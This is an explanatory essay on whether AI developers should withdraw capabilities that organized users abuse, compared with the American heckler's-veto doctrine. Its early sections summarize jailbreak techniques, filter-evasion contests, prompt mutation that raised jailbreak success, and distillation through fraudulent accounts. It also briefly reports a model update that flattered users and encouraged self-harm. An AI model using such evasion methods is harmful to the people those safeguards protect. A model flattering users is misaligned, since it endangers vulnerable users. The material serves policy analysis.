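# Should AI developers withdraw capabilities when adversarial users organize to abuse them?

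## What does it mean to withdraw a capability because users organize to abuse it?

A developer withdraws a capability when it removes or restricts something its AI could do, for all users or for a large class of them. For example, it can stop its image generator from drawing real people, close a feature in one country or switch off a whole model. Developers sometimes do this because a group of users has worked together to misuse the capability. The alternative is targeted enforcement, in which the developer bans the abusers' accounts, sues them or reports them to the police, and leaves the capability in place.

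Suppose an image tool has a million users, and five hundred of them agree on a forum to use it to make degrading pictures of real women. They share the prompts that work and post the results. The developer can act against those users, if it can find them, or change the tool for everyone.

Withdrawing a capability because users organize to abuse it is similar to a heckler's veto in American free-speech law, where the authorities suppress lawful speech because opponents react, or threaten to react, with disorder. Courts have mostly distrusted the heckler's veto because, as Patrick Schmidt explains in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, it gives opponents a reason to threaten violence instead of answering with their own speech. That law concerns governments and speakers, so the analogy to a company and its software may not hold.

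### How developers guard a model

A commercial AI model refuses some requests because its developer trained it to. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than a hundred experts, lists many simple ones, such as writing a request in Morse code or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. Many leading models now resist most of these tricks, but people keep finding new ones.

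Because training alone does not reliably prevent misuse, developers add safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those that look harmful. A false positive is a legitimate request that a classifier blocks, or a legitimate user whom the developer bans by mistake. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. The paper also notes that a filter on wording might block "breast stroke" but allow a request for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid.

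Filters have become much more precise since then. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false positive rate is lower still. But if a million people each make ten requests a day, a 0.05% refusal rate means 5,000 refusals daily.

Developers also choose how many mistakes to accept. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained in July 2026 that it puts a "safety margin" around dangerous cybersecurity requests. It blocks many harmless requests on purpose so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made the margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

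### From the whole model to a single account

The broadest response is to take the model offline. In the invented case, a million people lose the tool, including the forum. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, recounts that Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it cut off public access to Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak and a government order. This is technically easy to reverse because the developer still has the model, and Fable 5 later came back. A milder response is to replace the current model with an older one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm.

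A developer can also use training to remove the ability from the model itself, which leaves the rest of the tool running. It can filter the data before training, as OpenAI did with violent and sexual images for DALL-E 2, or try "unlearning", which is further training that suppresses an ability the model already has. Everyone with an honest use for the ability loses it too. If the image tool can no longer draw nude bodies, neither the medical illustrator nor the forum's members can use it for that.

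This is also the slowest response to carry out or undo. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, and that a filtering mistake may show up only at the end of a long training run, when the developer may have to start over. Restoring the ability could take another round of training, unless the developer kept the old version. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviors. For example, a developer might filter out much of virology, but would find it harder to remove the ability to make humiliating pictures of real people, because that is mostly the ability to make pictures of people.

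Blocking a class of requests means putting a rule or classifier in front of the model without changing the model itself. If the image tool stops drawing named people, the forum can't use it to target them, but a political cartoonist can't use it to draw them either. Unrelated requests, such as one for a picture of a lighthouse, still work. The developer can lift the block by changing a setting. In October 2025, OpenAI paused the use of Martin Luther King Jr.'s likeness in its video app, Sora 2, but kept the app open (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*).

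A limit by country takes the tool from everyone in that country but does not affect forum members elsewhere. It is simple to reverse, but a determined group can get around it fairly easily, so it reliably stops only the people who obey it. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, yet its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that supply it there through networks of fraudulent accounts.

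Tiered access keeps the capability for users whom the developer has verified or approved or, more crudely, for those who pay. People without money or acceptable documents lose access, and so do people with good reasons to stay anonymous. The developer can extend access to more users at any time. Five hundred forum members can probably afford a subscription, so requiring payment may do little except link each abuser to a card number. Abusers can also get in through verification programs. Anthropic found that impostors most often set up accounts through its programs for education, security research and startups, and it tightened the checks there.

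Account bans are the narrowest of the six responses and the only one that counts as targeted enforcement. A ban removes all of the abuser's access without affecting other users, unless the developer bans someone by mistake, which it can correct by restoring the account. But abusers come back under new names. Monitoring also misses some kinds of misuse, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that enforcement can get in the way of useful safety research.

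Anderljung and Hazell propose comparing these options by the share of harm each prevents and the share of legitimate value it destroys. Closing the image tool eliminates all the harm and all the legitimate value on that tool. If bans instead caught four hundred of the five hundred abusers and a hundred innocent users, and the abusers stayed away, they would remove about four-fifths of the harm and one ten-thousandth of the legitimate use. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, their summary of the paper, Anderljung and Hazell say that measures tend to become less targeted the closer they come to the underlying capability, but they still accept fairly blunt ones where the possible harm is severe.

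All six responses assume that the developer runs the model on computers it controls. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers that make it work, and run it themselves. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer of a hosted model can, among other things, monitor use, limit request rates, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model, but it loses these powers over every downloaded copy. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from a single site when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded, so the developer has to make any decision about withdrawal before it releases the model.

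### What coordination adds

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents and incompetence. Organized abuse is misuse by people who share targets, methods or accounts, rather than by many people acting separately. Separate rule-breaking is very common. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly and found that over a quarter had tried to make the chatbot produce something it had refused. If the same rate held for the image tool, some 250,000 of its users would have tried to get around a refusal at some point, compared with the forum's five hundred members. A developer therefore can't conclude that users are organizing just because it sees many jailbreak attempts in its logs.

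An organized group differs from a scattered crowd in having a shared stock of methods. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted online by 803 accounts between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these accounts, 632 had shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 had kept improving theirs for more than 100 days. The models from that period are long out of date, so the success rates mean little now, but the division of labor is still recognizable. A few persistent people develop methods that everyone else can copy, so one skilled member is enough to equip a whole forum. Anthropic accounts for this in its draft scale for jailbreak severity, where a method that is already public gets the top score for discoverability and one that takes months of specialist work can score zero.

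Groups also adapt quickly, so blocking one exact wording delays them only briefly. *PrompTrend* (2025), a study that tracked new jailbreaks across online platforms, found that 42.9% of them first appeared on Discord, a chat service where members can try a prompt, report back and adjust it within minutes. After OpenAI strengthened ChatGPT's defenses in November 2023, Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, raising the success rate from 48% to 86%.

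Volume matters most when no single request does any harm. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. A typical prompt asked for careful data analysis and would have looked innocent on its own. The abuse was recognizable because near-identical prompts arrived tens of thousands of times, and DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and followed the same timing. Coordination therefore makes abuse more powerful but also leaves traces that a lone abuser would not.

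Publicity is another factor. In January 2024, sexual images of Taylor Swift spread across social media and drew millions of views. The research firm Graphika traced them to the forum 4chan. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) reports that users there had held daily competitions for weeks to find words that got past the filters of popular image generators. A Graphika analyst said in CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* that Swift was not the forum's most frequent target among public figures. But hers was the case that went viral, and the social network X responded by blocking searches for her name for a few days.

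### What the groups want

Some groups abuse a capability to get it withdrawn. For example, illustrators who hate AI art might fill an image tool with vile pictures until its owner closes it. Other attackers want the output itself, such as pictures, scam letters or malware, and would lose their supply if the developer shut the capability down.

Attention is a separate motive for abuse. The 4chan competitions were a game in which members showed off what they could get past a filter, and people who play for attention may not care much which tool they use.

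The remaining kind of user tests or copies the system. Testers are often harmless and sometimes useful. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) reports interviews with people who attack language models for work or leisure. They spoke of curiosity, fun and concern, and many wanted to expose risks so that developers would not build them into future systems. Anthropic invites security researchers to send in jailbreaks of Fable 5. Copiers, such as the companies Anthropic accused of distillation, want the model to stay available at least until they have copied what they need.

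Real users often have mixed motives. Grosse and Ebert asked the jailbreakers in their study for their reasons, and found that entertainment, exploring the chatbot's limits and getting a specific piece of information were about equally common; 65 people named two of these and 38 named all three. The 4chan players wanted both to win the game and to get the pictures.

A protest can be just as hard to classify. In November 2024, artists testing OpenAI's video generator Sora leaked access to it, accusing the company of using them for publicity and asking for better treatment of artists. They said they were not against AI, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*. OpenAI shut off the tool after about three hours, at least temporarily, and apparently for every early user, not just the leakers, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's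 Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). Another artist in the program told the press that the protesters did not speak for most of its members, Engadget reported in *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*.

Other groups hide their aims deliberately. The resellers that Anthropic described mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers to make the pattern harder to see. A group that wants a capability withdrawn can hide its aim even more easily, by behaving like a group that wants the output. On the invented forum, a member who wants degrading pictures would type the same prompts as one who wants the tool shut down, although a shutdown would be a success only for the second.

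## What does American law say about the heckler's veto?

Since the 1940s, American courts have heard cases in which a crowd that wanted a speaker stopped made enough trouble to give the police a reason to stop the speech. Scholars and lower courts draw from these cases the rule that police may stop a lawful speaker only if violence is imminent and reasonable efforts to protect the speaker and restrain the crowd have failed. The Supreme Court has never said how much effort is enough, and scholars disagree about whether the rule is fair to the public, which pays for the policing.

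### Two meanings of the phrase

In law, only the government can impose a heckler's veto, for example by arresting a speaker or refusing a permit. As New Oxford Review's *The Sinner's Veto* puts it, "it is the government that vetoes free speech."

In everyday use, "heckler's veto" covers any case where a crowd drowns out a speaker. PEN America's *What Is a Heckler's Veto*, a guide from a writers' organization, applies the term to a March 2024 lecture at the University of Maryland, where audience members interrupted Congressman Jamie Raskin by shouting that he was "complicit with genocide." Some lawyers object to this usage. Above the Law's *Legal Experts Need to Stop Deliberately Misleading People About the First Amendment* (2022), an article on a legal news site, argues that the term fits only when police act against the speaker.

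The First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects free speech, limits what governments may do. So a student who shouts over a lecturer may break a university rule, but does not violate the lecturer's constitutional rights. Hecklers also have speech rights, within reasonable limits on time, place and manner. Above the Law (2023) notes that the ban on heckler's vetoes has never meant "freedom from being heckled."

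The law professor Harry Kalven coined the phrase "heckler's veto." *Rethinking the Heckler's Veto After Charlottesville* (Horley, 2018) quotes a passage on the problem from Kalven's 1965 book. A speaker can threaten the peace by urging a friendly crowd to violence, or by irritating a hostile audience until it attacks. Kalven called the hostile audience "a genuine puzzle either way it is decided." If the police may silence the speaker, hecklers can get anyone silenced by being hostile enough, but if they may not, the police may have to "go down with the speaker."

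### A priest wins and a student loses

In 1940, the Supreme Court decided a case that came close to a heckler's veto, *Cantwell v. Connecticut*. Jesse Cantwell, a Jehovah's Witness, had stood in a heavily Catholic part of New Haven and played passersby a record attacking their church. One listener testified that he felt like hitting Cantwell. Cantwell left when people confronted him, but Connecticut still convicted him of breach of the peace, and the Court unanimously reversed. *Costs and Challenges of the Hostile Audience* (Schauer, 2019) treats the case as a forerunner because only a few people had been listening, and begins the real line of cases in 1949.

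The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Terminiello v. Chicago* in 1949. Arthur Terminiello, a suspended Catholic priest, had given a violently antisemitic and anticommunist speech to between 800 and 1,000 people in a rented Chicago hall. Several hundred pickets, more than a thousand other protesters and seventy police officers were outside. People threw bricks, bottles and stones, and fighting broke out inside and outside the hall. A jury convicted Terminiello of disorderly conduct, and he was fined $100.

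The Court threw out the conviction by five votes to four. The trial judge had told the jury that it could convict Terminiello if his speech "stirs the public to anger" or "invites dispute." Justice William O. Douglas wrote that free speech is supposed to invite dispute, and may serve its purpose best when it makes people angry. The state could punish such speech only if it was likely to produce a clear and present danger of something far worse than annoyance or unrest.

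The holding was narrower than the National Constitution Center's summary, which says the Court ruled that protesters should not have a heckler's veto. The Court voided the verdict because the jury might have convicted Terminiello for speech that the Constitution protects, so Douglas did not have to decide whether the riot itself could have justified an arrest. Justice Robert Jackson, in dissent, thought it did, because Terminiello had provoked one mob and incited another. Schauer points out that Jackson barely separated a speaker's responsibility for supporters he stirs up from his responsibility for opponents he enrages.

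Two years later, in *Feiner v. New York* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a speaker even though his crowd had been much calmer. Irving Feiner, a student, stood on a box at a Syracuse street corner on the evening of March 8, 1949, and criticized President Truman, the city's mayor and the American Legion, a veterans' organization. Two police officers responding to a telephone call found 75 or 80 people, Black and white, filling the sidewalk and spreading into the street. By the Court's account, Feiner was trying to rouse the Black listeners against the white ones, and some of the crowd threatened to attack him. The police asked him to stop, then ordered him to, and arrested him when he kept talking. He received thirty days in jail.

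Six justices upheld the conviction. Chief Justice Fred Vinson agreed that the police must not become a tool for suppressing unpopular views, but wrote that they may act when a speaker "undertakes incitement to riot." Justice Hugo Black called the decision "a long step toward totalitarian authority." He thought the officers should first have made "all reasonable efforts to protect" Feiner, arresting the people threatening violence if necessary, and could silence him only if that failed.

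*Feiner* became the standard example of a court allowing a heckler's veto. Schauer thinks the case is less clear than its reputation suggests, because the opinion leaves open whether Feiner's offense was angering his enemies, inciting his friends or disobeying the police. *Hostile Audience*, an encyclopedia entry, reads the case more simply as allowing officers to stop a speaker, even if the speech is otherwise lawful, when police protection is inadequate and violence is an immediate threat. The entry also notes that there had been little disorder in Syracuse. The Court recorded only "some pushing, shoving and milling around."

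### The civil rights cases

In the 1960s the Court heard several cases in which the speakers were plainly peaceful and any threat came from the people watching. In *Edwards v. South Carolina* (1963), police in Columbia told 187 Black demonstrators who were marching and singing to disperse, saying they feared violence from onlookers, and arrested them when they refused. The Court reversed the convictions 8–1. Justice Potter Stewart called the facts "a far cry from the situation in *Feiner*." There had been no violence, and there were enough police at the scene throughout to handle any foreseeable violence.

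In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the Supreme Court heard the case of the Reverend B. Elton Cox, who received sentences totaling a year and nine months after leading about two thousand singing and clapping demonstrators in Baton Rouge. Officials argued that violence had been about to erupt. Justice Arthur Goldberg disagreed and wrote that the local and state police present seemed able to prevent it. He added that a state may not deny constitutional rights "simply because of hostility to their assertion or exercise."

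Kalven's phrase entered the Court's opinions a year later, in *Brown v. Louisiana* (1966). The Court overturned the breach-of-the-peace convictions of five Black men who had staged a quiet sit-in at a segregated public library. In a footnote, the lead opinion cited Kalven and warned of a heckler's veto if police could charge people with disturbing the peace just for using their First Amendment rights.

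In *Gregory v. Chicago* (1969), which Chief Justice Earl Warren called "a simple case," the Supreme Court reversed the convictions of civil rights marchers led by the comedian Dick Gregory. When onlookers turned aggressive, the police told the marchers to leave. The marchers refused, and the police arrested them instead of the hecklers. According to New Oxford Review, the marchers' only offense was disobeying that order. Justice Black, concurring, objected that Chicago's disorderly conduct ordinance was so broad that it let individual officers decide whom to arrest.

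Together these decisions left *Feiner* with little force. The Court has never overruled it, but Horley notes that no later case has followed it in upholding a speaker's conviction. Black's dissent now seems closer to the law than the majority opinion. But in *Edwards* and *Cox* the police could have kept order if they had tried, so the Court did not have to decide what officers may do when they try and fail.

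### The Court forbids a charge for hostility

*Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992) is the best evidence that the justices were not simply sympathizing with civil rights marchers. A white supremacist group wanted to demonstrate in Georgia against the federal holiday for Martin Luther King Jr. A county ordinance allowed officials to charge more for a permit when they expected a demonstration to need more policing. The group refused to pay and sued.

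The Court struck down the ordinance 5–4. Officials would have had to set the fee by estimating how angry the message would make people, so the amount would have depended on what the speaker said. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a government may not burden speech financially "simply because it might offend a hostile mob." The four dissenters mainly argued that the county had never charged anyone a fee on that basis. Schauer therefore speculates that all nine justices may have considered such a fee unconstitutional.

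Schauer also points out that the county adopted the ordinance after civil rights demonstrations, when it was overwhelmingly white and hostile. A fee that rises with local anger is highest for the least popular local groups. The ruling, won by a white supremacist group, therefore also protects civil rights marchers, who would have faced the highest fees in Forsyth County.

### The police who did too little

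*Bible Believers v. Wayne County* (2015) is the most detailed modern application of these cases. It was decided by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, whose rulings bind four states. In 2012 a group of Christian evangelicals went to the Arab International Festival in Dearborn, Michigan, wearing shirts with messages that many Muslims might find offensive. People in the crowd pelted them with water bottles. The evangelicals sued after police escorted them out. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the full court held, over some dissents, that the officials had violated the group's rights by removing it to protect it from a hostile audience.

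Wayne County said it had assigned more police to the festival than to a presidential visit. But the court's majority found that this force went "virtually unused," Courthouse News reported, as the officers had given a few verbal warnings and made one arrest. Judge Clay wrote that this could not count as a reasonable effort to control what he called "a group of rowdy youths." Two judges dissented in full and two in part.

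The worry about rewarding threats applies to removing speakers as well as arresting them. If officers could remove a speaker once a crowd became violent enough, hecklers would have a reason to "get really rowdy," according to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog hosted by Reason. The campus free-speech group FIRE and Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal organization that has represented silenced speakers, likewise warn that people repeat disruption that works. Courts have accepted these predictions about hecklers' behavior mostly because they are plausible.

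### What the police owe a speaker

Some points are reasonably clear. According to Schauer, the police may not begin by arresting the speaker, and the state may not prosecute someone for incitement because opponents reacted violently. A city may not refuse a permit just because it expects trouble. Even if stopping the speech is the only way to prevent violence, officers probably have to give the speaker a chance to leave voluntarily before they punish anyone for staying. They may also have to try removing the speaker without an arrest. Horley cites a legal treatise that recommends taking a peaceful speaker into protective custody, driving them to safety and bringing no charges.

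The police can also stop an entire event once fighting has broken out or is about to. Schauer sees no First Amendment problem with this if the danger is immediate and officers don't single out the speaker. He compares it to breaking up a bar fight, which officers do routinely even when the fight began with constitutionally protected words.

It is unclear whether a town may stop a rally when its own officers can't cope, or must first call in the county police, the state police and the National Guard. The question was nearly tested in 1977, when a small Nazi party announced a march in Skokie, Illinois, a Chicago suburb where about five thousand Holocaust survivors lived. The courts upheld the party's right to march, but Schauer notes that the Nazis never marched in Skokie, which people often forget. They held small events in Chicago instead, so no one found out what the village would have had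 to do.

In August 2017 white supremacists came to Charlottesville, Virginia, for a rally called Unite the Right. To free officers for it, the city's police asked two neighboring forces to take over all their emergency calls. Both agreed, but if they had refused, as they were free to do, residents who called for help that day would have had fewer officers to respond because of the city's duty to protect the speakers. For the first anniversary of the rally, Charlottesville gave no demonstration permits to anyone. Nobody sued, so no court ruled on whether violence one year can justify denying permits to all demonstrators the next year.

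It is also unclear whether officers may still rely on *Feiner* when they are truly overwhelmed. *Hostile Audience* treats the case as good law on that point, while Horley finds it "at a minimum doubtful" that local authorities can use it. Speakers may have no remedy if the police fail to protect them. Schauer notes that the Supreme Court has rejected a constitutional claim based on officials' failure to prevent private violence, and that federal law gives speakers no right to sue private people for interfering with their speech.

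In practice, police officers settle many of these questions on the street. According to a 2017 introduction by David Pozen for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the legal scholar Rachel Harmon argues that police departments, more than the law, determine which protests go ahead. The courts have put many restrictions on prosecutors and the officials who issue permits, but have left officers at the scene with wide discretion.

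In an earlier version of his essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Schauer called the doctrine "at best, murky." Wright (2017), in *The Heckler's Veto Today*, goes further and concludes that American legal culture is unlikely ever to agree on many of the open questions. He may well be right about the hard cases, where people's views of the speaker affect their views of the rule. But the core of the rule has more support than that suggests. Liberal justices developed it to protect civil rights marchers, a more conservative Court used it to protect white supremacists, and the Sixth Circuit used it to protect evangelical preachers. The disagreement is mostly about how far the police must go and who should pay.

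### Who pays for the protection

Schauer compiled figures on the cost of protecting speakers and demonstrators. The University of California, Berkeley estimated that it spent about $4 million in a single month on security for the actual or planned speeches of three people. The University of Florida spent $500,000 on one lecture by the white supremacist Richard Spencer. When about two dozen demonstrators gathered in Washington in 2018 to mark the anniversary of the Charlottesville rally, thousands of counterprotesters met them, and the city spent more than $2 million, or over $80,000 for each demonstrator.

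A city that spends this money can't spend it on school lunches or ambulances. Schauer's main worry is that the speakers, rather than voters, legislators or judges, largely decide how much a city spends protecting a rally. They do so by choosing how offensive to be: "the greater the provocation, the greater the reallocation." An extreme group can even provoke people deliberately to make a city it dislikes divert money from programs the group opposes.

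Pozen calls the result a "provocateur's privilege." In his view, the Court has stopped hostile communities from silencing neo-Nazis and has also made those communities pay extra so that the neo-Nazis can speak, a subsidy that grows with the hatred a speaker arouses.

The figures are real, but they don't show that the speaker should pay. Schauer acknowledges that a crowd can reduce the bill to almost nothing by staying peaceful. He also suspects that violence at rallies is common partly because officials rarely punish it. If so, a city could cut its costs by arresting more of the people who commit it. Charging the speaker would raise them, because opponents could then price a group out of the streets by threatening more violence. In the 1960s, such charges would have fallen hardest on civil rights marchers in hostile Southern towns.

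Pozen does not claim to have a better rule, and he doubts that First Amendment law could supply one unless courts reconsidered half a century of resistance to treating speech differently because of its content. Mark Edmundson, one of the scholars he introduces, suggests using technology to reduce the violence, including systematic surveillance of demonstration sites. This surveillance would also record peaceful demonstrators, and Pozen observes that some readers will see it as a new harm to democracy.

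### Should provoking violence count like inciting it?

Horley wants to let the police step in earlier. He starts from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Court held that a government may punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is "directed to" producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. This test is hard to meet. The Court has since protected a protester who shouted that the crowd would take the street "later," because that action was not imminent. Still, police may stop a speaker who tells a loyal crowd to pick up rocks and throw them at passersby now.

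The law sets no equally clear limit for speech that provokes its opponents to violence. In 1942 the Court upheld a conviction for calling someone a "damned Fascist," among other things, under an exception for "fighting words," meaning insults that tend to make the listener hit back. It has not upheld another conviction on that ground since. Horley considers this inconsistent, and proposes that the government be allowed to stop speech that is directed to provoking imminent violence and is likely to cause it.

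Suppose neo-Nazis walk through a neighborhood of Holocaust survivors and taunt them about their murdered relatives. Under Horley's test, police could stop the neo-Nazis before anyone threw a punch. A city still couldn't revoke a permit in advance, because no violence would be imminent. Horley thinks officers in Charlottesville could have declared the gathering unlawful as soon as armed groups came face to face and began trading insults. They did so after roughly an hour of fighting.

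The weak point of Horley's proposal is intent, as he admits in a footnote. People who incite a riot usually want one, but few speakers want their audience to attack them. Horley suggests that courts could ask only whether the speaker knew that violence would follow, or drop the intent requirement altogether. But then the test would depend entirely on whether violence was imminent and likely, and the crowd controls both. Opponents could meet the test by turning up armed and furious, and a speaker they had threatened beforehand would also "know" what was coming, as civil rights marchers often did. Only the intent requirement, the part Horley is most willing to give up, separates his proposal from the heckler's veto.

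Charlottesville is also an awkward example. By Horley's own account, a large group of white nationalists charged a line of counterprotesters with sticks and pepper spray. Jelani Cobb, another commentator Pozen introduces, argues that the rallygoers were a mob and that the main threat to public safety came from them rather than from a hostile audience. The police can arrest people for assault without a new theory of provocation. Virginia's unlawful assembly law also lets officers disperse a crowd before violence starts, although Horley believes a clearer standard would give them the confidence to do it.

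### When the crowd does the silencing

In *#Heckled*, Blackman (2020), a law professor, describes his experience with the everyday kind of heckler's veto. In March 2018, he went to the City University of New York's law school to give a talk on free speech. About thirty of its six hundred students wanted to hear him, and about fifty protested. For eight minutes, a handful of the protesters shouted over nearly everything he said. An administrator told them they could protest but could not keep anyone from speaking. She said she would be back but never returned. Blackman abandoned his lecture and responded to the protesters' arguments until they left, then took questions for more than an hour.

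Blackman distinguishes demonstrations from disruptions. Students may boo in the hallway, hold up signs at the back of the room, turn their backs or ask hostile questions, because the event can still go on. They may not make so much noise that nobody can hear the speaker. At Portland State University in 2019, a protester circled a speaker with a cowbell for more than an hour while campus police in the room did nothing. Blackman blames the university as well as the protester. The university is public, so its officers' inaction brought the everyday heckler's veto close to the legal one.

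The law school's dean defended the students' protest as a reasonable exercise of free speech because it was nonviolent and lasted eight minutes of a seventy-minute event, which then went ahead. Blackman replies that nobody in the room knew it would last only eight minutes. A more timid speaker might have left at once, and an angrier one might have shouted back and made things worse. On the dean's approach, whether the same conduct was acceptable would depend on the speaker's temperament.

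Blackman seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, although his own experience shows that shouting a speaker down can fail. Five people were in the room when he began and about thirty when he finished. The video drew more than 30,000 views, while most of his lectures get a few dozen. Schauer accepts that hecklers have free-speech rights but finds it "strained" to include a right to drown others out. He adds that interference is hard to define, since a drum, a graphic sign or even a neighbor's loud chewing can ruin a talk for some listeners but not others.

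Blackman recommends the University of Chicago's response to a protest as a model. A dean repeatedly asked chanting protesters to stop or leave, and police escorted them out after someone called for help. If a nonviolent protester refuses to go, Blackman would let the noise continue rather than have officers drag the student out. He would discipline the student afterward if the student meant to stop the speech, but he doubts that such punishments deter later students, because they soon forget them.

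He also doubts that courts can produce useful standards for these events, because rulings come years after the students have graduated. That is a fair complaint about remedies for the people involved, but a less convincing reason to give up on rules, because officials can learn them in advance. The Reverend Cox waited until 1965 for the Supreme Court to reverse his convictions, but when the Court decided *Gregory* four years later, it already had a rule to apply.

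## Does that reasoning apply to a private AI developer?

The First Amendment does not stop a private company from withdrawing its own AI product, but it becomes relevant when the government orders or forces the withdrawal. Part of the reasoning behind the heckler's veto rule still holds as moral advice to developers. It is unfair to take something useful from innocent people because others misbehaved, and unwise to reward people who misbehave to get it taken away. But the rule also assumes that the speaker did not supply the means of violence, whereas the developer built the tool that the abusers use.

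Courts have used the phrase "heckler's veto" about online speech. Legal writers do not seem to have applied it to AI capabilities in any depth, so the comparison has to draw on cases about other subjects.

### A company may close its own tool

The Chicago police used the power of the state when they arrested Dick Gregory's marchers, whereas a developer that switches off an image generator is deciding what to do with its own software. A paying customer might sue for breach of contract, but the dispute would be about what the company had promised.

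People who lose access to a large platform sometimes argue that it has become a public square. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), when it applied the First Amendment to a company that owned an entire town and had barred a Jehovah's Witness from handing out literature on the sidewalk. Courts have kept that exception narrow. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals refused to treat YouTube as a public forum merely because it invites everyone to post videos. Courts would probably treat an AI company with a billion users the same way.

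The First Amendment may even protect a developer's decision to withdraw a capability. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court treated social media companies' content moderation like a newspaper's editorial judgment (discussed in Paradis, *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, 2024). In August 2026, a federal district court in San Jose ruled that the First Amendment protects blocking content but not recommending it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026). If courts treat chatbots the same way, a state would find it hard to make a developer keep offering a capability the developer wanted to drop.

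### When officials are behind the withdrawal

The government can't avoid the First Amendment by getting a company to suppress speech for it. In the leading recent case, *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, sued Maria Vullo, a New York financial regulator who had pressed insurers to stop dealing with it after a school shooting. The NRA alleged that she had offered one insurer leniency over unrelated violations if it cut ties with the group. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed, holding that officials may not coerce private parties to punish or suppress views the government dislikes.

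Officials may still argue for what they want. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) puts the line between attempts to "convince" and attempts to "coerce." Courts look at the official's tone and regulatory power, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing.

Suppose an AI tool draws satirical cartoons of politicians, and a governor's supporters flood it with obscene requests to discredit it. The governor is free to say publicly that the company should close the tool. If she adds that the state will drop an investigation once the company does so, she has probably broken the rule in *Vullo*, and the result would be very close to a heckler's veto in the strict legal sense. *Vullo* would help a company much less if the governor wanted its model to stop writing malware, because she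 would be objecting to what the code does rather than to anyone's opinion.

Even people with a good claim may get nothing from it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court turned away social media users who blamed federal officials for the removal of their posts, largely because the users could not adequately link the platforms' decisions to the officials. AI users who lost a capability would face the same difficulty, especially if the developer had its own reasons for withdrawing it. The NRA did not win in the end either. The Second Circuit dismissed its suit in 2025, according to reports cited in an encyclopedia entry on the case, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. In June 2026, Senators Ron Wyden and Ted Cruz released a bill against such government pressure, the JAWBONE Act. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who supports most of the bill, notes that victims currently have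 few remedies.

A developer can sue on its own behalf if it is willing to fight the government. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the US government labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted demands to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. EFF considers the sanctions unconstitutional retaliation, and a court issued a preliminary injunction against them. EFF also objects on free-speech grounds to the export-control order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 in June 2026. The retaliation claim is simpler because punishing a company for its public stance can violate the First Amendment even if its model's output isn't speech.

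### Is a model's output speech?

Whether model output is constitutionally protected speech matters a great deal when a state directly orders a developer to withdraw a capability. If it is, the state may have to show that its order serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. If it isn't, the state can regulate a chatbot much as it regulates other products. FIRE warns that officials could then dictate what models produce and wouldn't need informal pressure.

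Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues for full First Amendment protection because Americans have a right to receive information, whatever its source, and because developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set guardrails. Barthold cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court protected an American's right to receive communist propaganda from China. On this view, readers' rights protect a chatbot's output even though the chatbot has no rights of its own.

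Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, reply that models lack intentions, so their output is not speech and users have no free-speech right to receive it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take a middle position. They expect courts to protect text a person produces with a model as an amplified form of that person's speech, without treating the model as a speaker. Salib, a law professor, denies that AI outputs are protected speech but would give them the weaker protection that covers tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers.

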